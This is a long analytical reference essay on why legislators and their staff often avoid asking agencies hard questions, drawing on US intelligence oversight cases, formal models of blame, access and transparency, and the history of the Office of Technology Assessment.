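Not asking may help a legislator avoid blame. Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, find scapegoats and "pass the buck".

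Weaver's general argument about political behavior applies easily to oversight. Suppose a legislator hears about a dangerous program and gets the agency to stop it. Voters may never learn that there was anything to stop, so she gets little credit. If she hears about it but fails to stop it, and it goes wrong, reporters will ask why she kept quiet. If she never heard about it, she can credibly say she did not know (plausible deniability) and blame the agency for not telling her.

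Deniability helps a legislator only if the public judges ignorance more leniently than inaction. It often seems to, perhaps because inaction is easier to prove. A briefing record shows that a senator was in the room, but anyone who blames her for not knowing has to show that she could have found out. She loses the excuse if somebody records that she turned the briefing down, so it helps her if the agency never formally offers one.

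### Attention after a scandal

These incentives change when a scandal breaks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, summarizes Johnson's "shock" account of intelligence oversight as a cycle. A shock sets off a short, well-publicized investigation, and legislators then watch the agencies closely for a while to prevent a repetition. Eventually they turn to other priorities, their monitoring lapses, and the conditions for the next scandal develop. The University of Georgia's *Congressional oversight* quotes Johnson as saying, after the leaks about the National Security Agency's surveillance, that it "really takes a shock" for members to focus their full attention.

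In his 2003 paper Johnson identified four such shocks since the early 1970s:

- newspaper reports in 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home;
- the exposure in 1986 of the secret operation to arm rebels in Nicaragua;
- an intelligence failure in Somalia in 1993, followed by the discovery in 1994 that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, was working for Russia;
- the attacks of September 11, 2001.

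He estimated that the resulting investigations added up to about three years of intense work. For the rest of the 28 years after 1975, oversight relied on a few members who were motivated enough to do it anyway. The competing demands on the others persisted. Johnson (2018) writes that lawmakers still feel pressure to raise campaign money and still worry about the next Bay of Pigs.

The account fits legislators' incentives well. After a shock, the public wants to know what Congress knew, so ignorance becomes embarrassing. Congress is also more willing to pass laws, so a member who finds something can do more about it. The account is less useful for prediction, because it is easy to label whatever made Congress act a shock afterwards. To avoid this, one has to judge the size of an event by something other than the response, such as the amount of coverage it received.

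### A worked illustration

These incentives can be written as a single inequality. The example and its numbers are invented for this reference. A legislator who cares only about her own political fortunes must decide whether to ask an agency about a program.

- Bad news exists with probability p = 0.3.
- If nobody acts on it, it surfaces later with probability q = 0.5.
- If she asks and finds bad news, she is able to act on it with probability a.
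- Acting earns her G = 4.
- Having known and not acted costs her L = 10 if the news surfaces.
- Not having known costs her M = 3 if the news surfaces.
- Asking costs her c = 0.3 in time and effort.

If she asks, she pays c whatever she finds. With probability p there is bad news. She then either acts and earns G, or cannot act and loses L if the news comes out. If she doesn't ask, she loses M when there is bad news and it surfaces. Asking therefore pays if

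p[aG − (1 − a)qL] − c > −pqM.

With these numbers, asking is worth 2.7a − 1.8 and not asking is always worth −0.45.

| Chance of being able to act | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.26 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.8 | +0.36 | −0.45 |

A legislator should ask only if a, her chance of acting, is above 0.5. A junior member of the minority party, whose chance might be 0.2, does better not to ask.

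Even if c were zero, she still wouldn't ask, because she would gain by asking only if a were above about 0.39. The remaining obstacle is the extra blame for having known, which is the gap between L and M. If that gap were also zero, any legislator with some chance of acting would gain by asking.

A bigger reward for success would not help her much either, because she would rarely receive it. With a at 0.2, G would have to rise from 4 to more than 17.5.

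More leaks could even discourage her from asking. If bad news were certain to surface, she would ask only if a were above 0.57, rather than 0.5, because exposure does more harm to a legislator who knew than to one who did not. In this example, greater exposure encourages questions only when M is above 7.5.

Two remedies work better. One is to give her more power to act, which here means raising a above 0.5. The other is to increase M, the penalty for not knowing. With a at 0.2, M would have to exceed 8.4, so voters would have to punish her ignorance almost as severely as knowing inaction. The remedies also reinforce each other, since with a at 0.4, M needs to exceed only 4.8. Reducing L would work too, but only by making it safer for legislators to know about a problem and do nothing.

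The illustration leaves out that many legislators care about the public as well as themselves, and that some would like to know that a program is sound. It also assumes that a legislator's power to act is fixed, although a member who learns something shocking may win allies because of it. These omissions mostly make asking look worse than it is. On the other hand, the illustration assumes that acting always benefits the legislator, and acting against a popular agency or one's own party may not.

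### Does more power lead to more questions?

There is some evidence that it does. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein (2018) collected 14,431 "infractions" by federal agencies, which were criticisms in inspectors general's reports, GAO's lists of agencies' main challenges and newspaper editorials. He checked whether Congress held a hearing on each one within a year, and whether the criticism came up again the following year.

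Committees were most likely to hold a hearing when the views of the committee, the full Congress and the agency made new legislation a credible threat. The hearings also seemed to work, since infractions that received one were 18.5 percent less likely to recur than similar infractions that did not. But committees may have chosen problems that agencies were already inclined to fix, and comparing similar infractions can't entirely rule that out.

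Feinstein gives the example of a law Congress passed in 2000, after failed Firestone tires had caused more than a hundred deaths. The law ordered the federal road safety agency to set up a system for collecting and analyzing data on defects. The agency delayed, and in 2002 members of a House subcommittee sharply criticized its administrator at a hearing. The agency completed the first phase nine months later. Congress had written the law and could write a stricter one, so the members had good reason to expect that their questions would make the agency act.

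This supports the first remedy only indirectly, because every infraction in the data was already public. A committee that held no hearing was ignoring a known problem rather than choosing not to learn about one.

Feinstein also finds that committees sometimes keep quiet for nearly the opposite reason, because they fear that a hearing would prompt the full Congress to pass a law they oppose. Giving Congress more power to act would make such a committee ask fewer questions. He recommends choosing committee members who better represent the whole chamber, and giving several committees authority over the same agency so that no single committee can block inquiry into a subject.

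The second remedy requires somebody to establish what the legislator could have known. Otherwise voters cannot tell a member who turned down a briefing from one the agency deceived, and a heavier penalty for ignorance would fall on both.

### Waiting for the alarm

An overseer may also have reasons to look less that serve the public, unlike the reasons discussed so far, which seemed to help the legislator while harming everyone else.

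The best-known argument, in McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), distinguishes two methods of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agencies' actions on its own initiative to find violations and discourage new ones. In fire-alarm oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agencies' decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy. A Congress that holds few routine inspections may look negligent when it has sensibly chosen fire-alarm oversight.

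Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare set out the article's assumption that members want credit and to avoid blame. Fire alarms suit such members. A patrol spends most of its time on programs that turn out to be fine, and a legislator gets no credit for confirming that. With a fire alarm, the people who suffer from a decision do most of the searching. They bring her a specific complaint and are grateful if she resolves it. This removes much of her cost of asking in the inequality, and the complainants' support may help her act.

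Congress has to set up alarms before it can rely on them. The slides list what a system needs, including access to information for outsiders, a right to challenge decisions in court and help for people with a shared grievance to organize. An overseer who relies on alarms wants to hear them, unlike one who is willfully ignorant. One can test whether a committee is using alarms as an excuse by checking what it has done to keep them working.

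Intelligence oversight fails this test badly because outsiders cannot complain about a program they don't know exists, and people under secret surveillance usually don't know they are being watched. Partly for this reason, Johnson writes, Congress relied mainly on patrols after 1975. Some of the alarms that did go off, such as the September 2001 attacks, came too late to prevent much.

The argument is more convincing for a benefits office or a tax agency, where millions of people deal with the agency and know when it has treated them badly. But Johnson reports that the political scientist Joel Aberbach found patrols more common than responses to alarms even in the domestic policy areas he studied. Aberbach attributed this to the public's growing unhappiness with government in the 1970s and 1980s, which let members earn credit by looking for problems themselves.

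Someone also has to respond when the alarm rings. Hall and Miler (2008) point out that scholars had learned much about the rules through which Congress controls agencies but far less about when individual legislators decide to step in. Ten years after the original article, McCubbins returned to the subject with Arthur Lupia in *Learning from Oversight* (1994), which describes one group of scholars who assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators and another who assume that oversight is sufficient. One has to check how well a particular alarm works.

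### Leaving it to a stricter agency

*A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators* (Tai, 2013) describes a case in which legislators should stay away from evidence even if they have the time and skill to judge it. Tai's example is the approval of new drugs in the United States. Drug companies run the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results. Tai argues that if Congress reviewed them instead, companies might supply weaker evidence.

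The reason is that a company only needs to satisfy whoever makes the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any trial Congress expects 6 points of benefit from always rejecting a drug and 4 from always approving it. In Tai's model, following a trial that is right with probability g gives Congress 10g points, so Congress would accept a favorable trial that was at least 60 percent accurate, and the company might not make it any more accurate than that. If the FDA expected 8 points from always rejecting and 2 from always approving, it would require 80 percent accuracy. Congress gets a more accurate trial by letting the FDA decide, or by forbidding the company to approach Congress directly.

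The FDA can also be so strict that research costs the company more than the chance of approval is worth, and the company gives it up. The agency has to stay independent of the company. Tai suggests that if the company can influence the agency's preferences, ethics rules for officials are more promising than compulsory disclosure.

His argument is a good defense of delegation, but it needs three separate parties: the legislature, a strict regulator and the company that supplies the evidence. The CIA subcommittees of the 1950s dealt only with the CIA, so when members left the agency's conduct to the agency, no stricter regulator was demanding better evidence on their behalf.

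### Knowing less in order to punish

Another defense of ignorance comes from the economics of incentives, which studies a "principal" who relies on an "agent" to do something. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that a principal can be worse off when information about the agent's performance becomes easier to get, because the agent then has less reason to believe her threats.

Suppose a committee tells an agency it will cancel a program if the agency misses a deadline. If the agency misses it and the committee knows nothing else, the committee cancels the program. But if the committee reads the files, it may learn that the delay was bad luck and the program is still worth having, so it relents. The agency can foresee this, so it works less hard to meet the deadline. The committee would have a better chance of getting the program on time if it couldn't hear the excuse. Crémer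 (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, adds that cutting the flow of information can give an agent stronger incentives to reveal what it privately knows.

The argument applies to few real cases of legislators who don't ask. In the example, the committee still has to know that the agency missed the deadline, and it gains only by not knowing the details that would tempt it to forgive. It also needs the power to carry out its threat, but the Senate's intelligence committee could not stop a satellite program even after voting against it twice. Finally, the agency has to know about the policy beforehand, so a committee using ignorance this way would announce that it will judge by results and accept no excuses. Stennis instead told James Schlesinger to go ahead, which is closer to forgiving the agency in advance.

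### When watching makes experts timid

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, argues that a principal benefits from seeing the results of an agent's actions, but that seeing the actions themselves can make expert agents ignore their own judgment.

In his example, an expert is equally likely to be good or bad, and neither he nor the principal knows which. The world is in one of two equally likely states, say "threat" and "no threat". A good expert always recognizes a threat but guesses when there is none. A bad expert guesses in both states. The expert wants the principal to think he is good.

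An expert who sees signs of a threat is therefore more likely to be good (probability 3/5) than one who sees none (1/3). Suppose the principal observes the expert's report and expects it to be honest. If he correctly says "threat", she puts the chance that he is good at 2/3. If he wrongly says "no threat", she knows he is bad, because a good expert never misses a threat. If there turns out to be no threat, she learns nothing about him from either report. Saying "threat" therefore never makes him look worse than saying "no threat", so he has no reason to report honestly when he sees no signs of one. In the equilibria that remain, he says the same thing whatever he sees and is right half the time.

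If the principal sees only whether the agent was right, he has no such reason to pretend. He follows his own evidence and is right 5/8 of the time. Success raises the principal's estimate of his ability to 3/5, and failure lowers it to 1/3. Prat gives the lower figure as 2/5, but his assumptions imply 1/3.

One serious argument for leaving some internal work private is that, if legislators read every draft, an analyst may write whatever a clever analyst would be expected to write. Prat notes that more than thirty countries had adopted open government codes, and that all of them allowed some secrecy while a decision was being made.

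But his result holds only when one report is much better evidence of ability than the other. If the good expert in the example mistook safety for a threat at most a quarter of the time, he would report honestly even when observed. The principal should then watch his actions too, because she would learn more about him. The model also covers only experts who have no interest in the decision beyond their reputation. It leaves out experts who are breaking the law or hiding a failure, which is what much oversight exists to discover.

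Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* challenges Prat's confidence in observing results. It shows that observing results can leave the principal worse off too when some mistakes do more harm than others. An expert who wants to be right as often as possible may pick the more likely answer even when being wrong about it would be disastrous.

Prat's argument therefore gives a committee some reason to leave analysts' drafts alone, provided it can later see how their judgments turned out. Prat finds that the less likely a principal is to observe the results, the more she risks by observing the actions. A committee that doesn't expect to learn the results would do better to seek them out than to look at nothing, because without seeing either it could not tell a good agency from a bad one. Stennis's position might have been defensible if he had asked Schlesinger to report back after the operation,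 but neither account of their conversation mentions such a request.

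## How does relying on the overseen party for information discourage questions?

Whether a legislator asks a question also depends on who would answer it. An overseer who gets most of her information from the agency she oversees has to consider how its officials will react. They may tell her less in future, or tell her things she isn't allowed to repeat. They may also know about her own mistakes. The agency often employs most of the people who understand the subject.

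### Losing access

Spaulding, who worked as a CIA lawyer and as a senior aide on both intelligence committees, writes in *Building Checks and Balances for National Security Policy* that the committees rely largely on the agencies for the information they need. The committees have tried to build trust, so that officials expect members to protect secrets and members don't have to play "20 Questions" to learn anything.

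Trust can make a committee much better informed, but it also gives the committee something to lose. In an example invented for this reference, an agency volunteers information worth v = 1 in every period while the committee stays friendly. The committee could ask one hostile question that would gain it g = 5, but the agency would then stop volunteering anything. The committee values information one period away at 0.9 of its present value, information two periods away at 0.81, and so on. The information it would lose is therefore worth

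0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

The committee would gain 5 and lose 9, so it stays polite. Two changes would make it ask.

| Situation | Value of the information lost | Does the committee ask? |
|---|---|---|
| The agency is the only source, indefinitely | 9 | No |
| An independent source would replace half | 4.5 | Yes |
| The committee has two periods left after this one | 1.71 | Yes |

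The independent source can be worse than the agency, as long as it replaces more than four-ninths (about 44 percent) of what the agency volunteers. A committee with seven periods left would also ask, since it would lose 4.7, but one with eight left would not. Patience makes this committee less willing to ask, though it is usually a virtue in an overseer.

The example probably exaggerates the danger, because it assumes the agency will certainly retaliate and never relent. If the chance of retaliation were below five-ninths, the committee would ask. Agencies also need committees to support their budgets, and since 1980 the law has required them to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" and to supply information on intelligence activities. But the Congressional Research Service's *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* explains that the law makes an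 exception for protecting sensitive sources and methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters". Officials therefore have the most discretion over the programs that are hardest for members to learn about elsewhere.

There is little direct evidence of retaliation. Spaulding describes the committees' dependence but gives no case of an agency cutting one off for a hostile question. Her closest example is the intelligence and judiciary committees' attempts to learn the legal basis for the government's warrantless surveillance after September 11, 2001. They had to wait many months and threaten subpoenas before they received the documents. Such delays also make asking questions more burdensome, but officials may have delayed only to protect the program, not to punish the committees for asking.

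Officials also withhold information because they fear leaks. In 1980 President Carter did not tell Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate's intelligence committee, about the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran until it was over. Bayh was furious and said Carter "had a thing about not being able to trust the committee". A senior Republican on the same committee took Carter's side, saying, "To hell with the Congress." A member who saw this could reasonably conclude that her access depended on what the White House thought of her, even though Carter was not punishing anyone for asking a question.

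A committee that stays polite to protect its access is not willfully ignorant, because it wants the answer but would have to give up other information to get it. An observer could distinguish this from willful ignorance by seeing how the committee responds when someone outside the agency offers the same facts. A committee that feared losing access would accept them if it could do so quietly. A senator who writes to an AI developer has the same reason to stay polite if the developer answers voluntarily, since it is free to ignore her next letter.

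### Knowing without being able to check

Sometimes the agency does tell a legislator what it is doing, but in a way that lets her do little with the information. The most restricted briefings in Congress go to the "Gang of Eight" or the "Gang of Four". Under a 1980 law, a president can limit notice of an especially sensitive covert action to the Gang of Eight, the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. The Gang of Four is the committee leaders alone. Officials brief them mainly on sensitive programs for collecting intelligence, by custom and without any basis in statute.

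Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that members of the Gang of Eight "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss what they hear with committee colleagues, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, also complained that he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings under President George W. Bush, and that the administration and the agencies "called the shots".

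Because of these limits, members also can't ask their staff to find out after the meeting whether the program has changed. As Spaulding points out, the only written record is whatever the executive branch keeps, so when a leader leaves the committee, it may have no one who knows what she heard. Meanwhile, the other members may hold hearings on a related subject without knowing that they are missing the most important facts.

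Senator Rockefeller became vice chairman of the Senate committee in January 2003. His staff said that officials first told him about the warrantless surveillance program on 17 July that year, according to UPI (2005). That day he handwrote a letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, which Media Matters (2006) reproduces. Rockefeller wrote that the activities raised "profound oversight issues". He added that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" them because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or counsel.

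With the invented numbers from the previous section, a legislator with a 0.2 chance of being able to act on bad news can expect −3.2 if she has heard it and −1.5 if she hasn't. A closed briefing lowers her chance of acting because she can't recruit allies. If she misses the briefing, she also stays free to discuss whatever later appears in the newspapers.

Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after the program had become public. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, had attended the same briefings. According to The Washington Times (2005), he responded that a senator has significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools". Roberts said Rockefeller could have brought his concerns to him. He said he did not remember Rockefeller objecting, but did remember him telling the vice president many times that he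 supported the program.

Other defenders of restricted briefings agree that members have options. Members can complain to the president or to congressional leaders, or try to withhold money from a program. Withholding money is difficult because a member has to win the votes of colleagues who may not know what they are voting on.

The letter is good evidence that Rockefeller had doubts at the time and wanted help resolving them, which is the opposite of willful ignorance, but it is weaker evidence that he pursued them. He told NBC News, in *A glimpse inside the supersecret world of intel*, that the administration never addressed his concerns and that he did not know whether Cheney had even seen the letter. Michael Hayden, who gave many of the briefings as NSA director, has said that nobody at them ever suggested stopping the program. Both men may be right, since a member can have serious doubts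 about a program without feeling sure enough to demand its end.

The rule that kept Rockefeller from consulting anyone may also have been weaker than he thought, and mostly a custom. The Congressional Research Service finds that arguably no statute restricts how committee leaders share what they hear with other committee members. In the 1970s, Bayh and his Republican counterpart, Barry Goldwater, chose which secrets to share with the full committee and which to keep to themselves. Breaking the custom would still have been risky for Rockefeller, because the administration could have responded by telling him less.

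Without a shared record, disputes about what members said are hard to settle afterwards. In March 2004, after Justice Department lawyers had concluded that parts of the surveillance program lacked legal support, the White House called an emergency meeting of the Gang of Eight and did not invite anyone from the department. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, later testified that the leaders' consensus was to continue the program. Rockefeller, Nancy Pelosi and Tom Daschle all denied that there was a consensus. Pelosi had written a letter of concern about the surveillance, but she said in 2005 that she could not release it because it was classified.

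For the same reasons, the number of briefings shows little about what Congress knew. When the NSA's collection of phone records and monitoring of email became controversial, the White House sent reporters a list of 22 briefings on the law behind one program and 13 on the law behind the other. Rockefeller was unconvinced. "It's playing with words," he said in WFDD's *What Did Congress Really Know About NSA Tracking*. "What does 'brief' mean?"

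Congress has since loosened the rules somewhat. A law for fiscal year 2010 requires the president to give all members of the intelligence committees access to a Gang of Eight notification within 180 days, or to explain why not. A worried leader may therefore be able to talk to colleagues by then. It is less clear how much the change helps with Gang of Four briefings, which have no statutory procedure.

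### What the agency knows about its overseer

The party under review may be able to show that the overseer has made mistakes. Leaver (2009) argues in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* that this can make even public-spirited officials too lenient, because they avoid decisions that would lead an interest group to complain, or "squawk", about their errors. Her examples are regulators rather than legislators, but other officials also want to avoid criticism. She cites a manager in Britain's National Health Service who said that after nearly 20 years he had no intention of making a mistake that someone could criticize.

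In Leaver's model, a regulator decides whether to be tough on a company or generous to it. She should be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high. The company knows its costs, but the regulator has only imperfect evidence of them. She wants to make the right decision, but she also wants others, such as future employers, to think she is capable. The company announces beforehand that it will publicize her mistake if she is wrongly tough and keep quiet if she is generous.

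Suppose, with invented numbers, that able regulators read the evidence correctly 90 percent of the time and less able ones 60 percent. The two kinds of regulator are equally common, as are low and high costs. If every regulator follows her evidence, outsiders who see a tough decision turn out well will put the chance that she is able at 60 percent. If it turns out badly, they will put it at 20 percent. After a generous decision, they will keep it at 50 percent, because outsiders cannot learn from the company's silence whether she was right.

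Now suppose the evidence suggests that costs are low. If an able regulator is tough, she can expect her reputation to average 56 percent, which is better than the 50 she would get for generosity. A less able regulator can expect only 44 percent:

0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44.

She therefore protects her reputation by being generous, even though she thinks the company should face a tough decision.

A less able regulator will be generous when the evidence calls for toughness only if she cares a great deal about her reputation. In this example, having outsiders certain that she is able, rather than certain that she is less able, must be worth more than 3.3 times as much to her as the satisfaction of a right decision. The bias is also limited, because once outsiders expect less able regulators to be generous, they treat toughness as a sign of ability. Even if she cared only about her reputation,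 she would still be tough about 87 percent of the time when the evidence called for it.

Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. A commission can start a formal review of a company's rates, and when costs have fallen, a review should lead to lower bills. She expected commissioners with longer terms to start more reviews, because they have more years to enjoy having done the job well and less reason to worry about their next job. The rival theory, "capture", predicts that longer terms lead to fewer reviews, because it is easier for a company to buy the loyalty of a regulator who will be there for a long time.

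Leaver (2007), the working version of the article, covers 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Lengthening terms from five to six years raised the chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The effect was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. Five states changed the length of their terms during the period, mostly by shortening them. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 64 to 5 percent in those states, and from 57 to 25 percent in states that kept long terms.

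These results count against the capture theory, but they have weaknesses as evidence for Leaver's own. The records do not consistently show whether the commission or the company started a review, so she counted both kinds and adjusted for factors that would lead a company to request one. The comparison of states that changed their terms uses only five states. Leaver also estimates that a term one year longer saved a household about $20 a year, but she assumes the household used around 30,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. A typical American household uses roughly a third of that, so the saving was probably closer to $7.

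The evidence on terms can be reconciled with the example about access, in which a committee with little time left was more willing to ask, although the two seem to conflict. A member's reputation matters to her even after she leaves the committee and has no more use for access. For example, a member in her last year on the House Intelligence Committee may no longer care whether the CIA returns her calls, but she still cares what it could tell voters about her.

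An intelligence agency could reveal, for example, that a legislator had known about a program she now condemns. Stephen Knott argues in *The CIA's Greatest Fear* (The National Interest, 2014) that members of the intelligence committees have repeatedly denied knowing about operations that officials had described to them. In 1984 the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbors. Its director briefed the House committee in January and the Senate committee twice in March, yet members claimed to be shocked when the press reported the mining in April. According to Senator Patrick Leahy, members of the committees voted differently after the story broke.

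Knott's other main example is the waterboarding of terrorism suspects. Pelosi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee, attended a CIA briefing in September 2002. She later said nobody had told her the agency was using the technique, but notes of the meeting contradict her. Knott adds that officials who were there confirmed her participation, as did Leon Panetta later, when he was the CIA's director. His article is an opinion piece defending the CIA, and a member will find it hard to challenge notes of a closed briefing when she may not have been allowed to take her own.

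In these cases, as in Leaver's model, officials had little reason to publicize what a member had heard as long as she left them alone, but a strong reason once she attacked them. A member who foresees this may not start an inquiry that would draw attention to her earlier silence. But neither case shows that the threat worked. Pelosi criticized the CIA anyway, and by 2014 the agency was fighting over the release of a classified report on its interrogations. Members who had not attended the early briefings had no such silence to explain, which is a reason to let newcomers take part in an inquiry into an old program.

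In Leaver's model, the bias disappears if the public learns about every mistake, including generous ones, because a less able regulator then can't hide its lack of ability. The bias also disappears if the public learns about no mistakes, so it arises only when the source reports just the mistakes it dislikes. An outside investigator who publicized excessive leniency could in principle correct the bias, although the company would still have better information.

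### Borrowed expertise

An overseer may also depend on the overseen party to do some of her work. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, describe lobbying as a "matching grant" of policy information, political intelligence and labor to carefully chosen legislators. They argue that political scientists have been wrong to treat it as a way to buy votes or persuade legislators. A legislator with few staff can do more on a subject when a lobbyist supplies the research and drafting, even if her views don't change.

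This can lead her to ask fewer questions even if nobody wants to silence her. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an aide has 40 hours a month to spend on a company's industry. Investigating a complaint about the company takes 10 hours and is worth 6 to her. Drafting a section of a bill that the company supports also takes 10 hours but is worth only 5, so she investigates four complaints. Then the company's lawyers offer to prepare first drafts, which cuts her time per section to 5 hours. She can now draft eight sections, worth 40 in total, while four investigations are worth 24, so she stops investigating.

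The aide thinks as highly of the investigations as she did before, but the company has made other work more productive, so she does that instead. She isn't willfully ignorant, because she doesn't mind what the complaints would reveal.

But the same help could lead to more questions. If the aide had always planned to investigate two complaints and draft two sections, the company's offer would save her 10 hours, enough to investigate a third complaint. The effect depends on how she uses that time and on who offers the help. A company's rivals or critics can help her ask hard questions, just as its lobbyists can help her draft a friendly bill. A committee that hears from both sides may be better equipped than one that hears from neither. The intelligence committees have few such groups around them, so they get much less of this help.

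Agencies can also direct their requests to the legislators who are least able to examine them. Spaulding writes that intelligence agencies have become good at going around the intelligence committees to the appropriators, who had a very small staff looking at the intelligence budget. A law forbids agencies to spend money on intelligence unless Congress has specifically authorized it, but for years the spending bills included a standard sentence deeming the funds authorized.

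Emergency spending requests had a similar effect after the September 2001 attacks, because they did not have to go through the intelligence committees. For the 2005 fiscal year, the president's regular budget included only 20 percent of the money that the CIA's Counterterrorism Center had determined it would need. Spaulding concedes there were good reasons for using emergency requests at first, but adds that they also made the president's budget look smaller. The members and staff who knew most about the programs had no formal role in reviewing most of that money.

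### When a biased source is still worth asking

An overseer can still learn from what an agency tells her, even if the agency has an interest in the outcome, as long as that interest is close enough to hers. Another invented example shows how close. A program needs somewhere between $0 and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The agency knows the right figure but always wants $10 million more. The committee wants to provide the right amount and can't check what the agency says.

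If the committee believed whatever figure the agency gave, the agency would add $10 million to the right amount, so an exact figure isn't credible, but a vaguer answer can be. Suppose the agency says only whether the program needs less or more than $30 million, and the committee responds with $15 million or $65 million, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the right amount is $20 million, the agency would like $30 million. It prefers $15 million to $65 million, so it truthfully says "less". If the right amount is exactly $30 million, the agency wants $40 million, which is equally far from both offers. If the right amount is more than $30 million, it truthfully says "more".

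If the committee didn't ask, it would provide $50 million and miss the right amount by an average of $25 million. The agency's vague answer reduces that average error to $14.5 million, so asking is clearly worthwhile even though the committee knows the agency is biased.

The committee could do even better by promising to provide whatever the agency requests. It would then always overspend by $10 million, which is less than its average error after hearing the vague answer. It could also subtract $10 million from the request to learn exactly what the program needs, but only because it had promised not to cut the budget in response. Some deference that looks like a lack of curiosity may be a bargain of this kind.

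Relying on the agency's answer helps the committee only while their interests are close. As the excess the agency wants grows, the dividing line in its vague answer falls, reaching zero at $25 million. From that point on, the agency would say "more" whatever the truth was, so its answer would be useless. The committee must also know roughly how large the bias is. If it thinks the agency wants $10 million too much and the real figure is $40 million, it will trust answers it should ignore.

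Other sources make these conditions less strict. A second informant with the opposite bias has a reason to correct the agency's exaggerations, provided he knows the facts and doesn't collude with the agency. The prospect of a later audit would also help, because officials who expect someone to check their figures have more to lose by inflating them.

An agency and a committee are likely to have similar interests on many routine subjects, such as whether a satellite works or how many analysts a program needs. Their interests are likely to differ most when the committee asks whether officials broke the law or misled Congress. An official who did either wants the committee to believe that nothing happened, and would say so whether or not it was true.

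## Why do committee staff hold back, and why do legislatures cut their own experts?

Committee staff do much of the daily work of oversight, so when a committee does not ask a question, an aide may have made that decision. Aides depend on the same officials as their members do, and they have less to gain from a successful inquiry. House committees also employ far fewer aides than in the early 1990s, because the House chose to cut their number.

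### What oversight staff do

Joel Aberbach, a political scientist, ranked the methods committees use by how often they use them. Johnson gives the top six from Aberbach's 1990 study, in order:

1. conversations between committee staff and agency officials;
2. evaluations of programs by Congress's support agencies, such as GAO;
3. oversight hearings;
4. staff investigations and field studies;
5. hearings on whether to renew a program;
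6. evaluations of programs by the committee's own staff.

Members themselves are most involved in the hearings, and even there staff help choose the witnesses.

The ranking shows how often committees used each method, not how much they learned from it. A phone call takes minutes while a field study takes weeks, so calls would probably rank first even if they revealed little. Still, the ranking suggests that routine oversight depends heavily on officials being willing to talk. An aide who embarrasses a helpful contact may find him less helpful next time, so she, like the committee, has reason to worry about losing access.

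Aides may make many of these calls to ask what a program needs rather than to find problems with it. Aberbach found that most oversight "takes place in a general advocacy context", where the committee broadly supports the program it is reviewing.

### Working for the chair

Unlike members of Congress, who answer to voters, aides answer to the member who employs them. For the majority's committee staff, that is normally the chair. Two-thirds of the senior staff Aberbach interviewed said chairs had the most influence on oversight decisions. "Oversight is driven by the chairman," a senior aide on the Senate's intelligence committee told Johnson in 2003.

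An aide therefore has to guess which findings her chair will use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking a lead takes her a week and that three leads in ten are sound. If the chair would pursue four out of five sound leads, a week's checking has a 24 percent chance of producing one he pursues. If he would pursue only one in five, the chance is 6 percent. She may then spend the week on a bill instead, even though nobody has told her to avoid the subject.

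A chair whose aides know what he would rather not know can stay ignorant without ever refusing information. He may never have to interrupt a CIA director, as John Stennis reportedly did. An aide may be curious but see no point in asking, or she may learn the facts and keep them to herself, which gives the chair plausible deniability.

Staff files could show that aides held back, if they include leads that an aide wrote down but never sent to the chair. And if the same staff start asking about a subject as soon as a new chair arrives, they probably had the skill to ask about it before.

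### The next job

Aides also have careers to consider. Oleszek reports that analysts blame a decline in oversight partly on "eroding salaries for investigative staff members". Poor pay gives an experienced investigator a reason to leave, and the agencies and companies she has been watching are natural places to apply because they need people who know the subject.

The prospect of a job with a company she helps oversee could make an aide more timid or more thorough. The company may not want to hire someone who has embarrassed it, but it may pay well for someone who has shown she can find its weaknesses. Leaver's results for electricity regulators with short terms are consistent with timidity, but those commissioners made decisions in their own names, while an aide's work mostly appears under a member's name.

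Hiring people from the agencies can help a committee because they know what to ask. A committee that refused to hire them would avoid some conflicts of interest but lose that knowledge. When one of these aides leaves, the committee loses her contacts and her memory of what officials said before.

### The office Congress closed

A legislature can depend less on the party it oversees by employing its own experts. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees too often took their scientific advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. A committee has the same problem when it asks an AI developer to explain the risks of the developer's own models. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that members needed their own sources "to ask sharper questions" of officials.

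Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) that year. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes how it worked. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its governing board. Committee chairs could request studies for themselves or on behalf of the ranking member or a majority of the committee. Federal agencies had to give the office the information it requested, and the board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. The office set out policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend a policy.

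OTA was small, with a budget that reached $21.3 million in 1995 and a legal limit of 143 staff from 1985, though it also used many contractors. In just over two decades it produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents. Then Republicans won control of Congress, and the new majority stopped OTA's funding. It closed on 29 September 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The OTA Legacy*.

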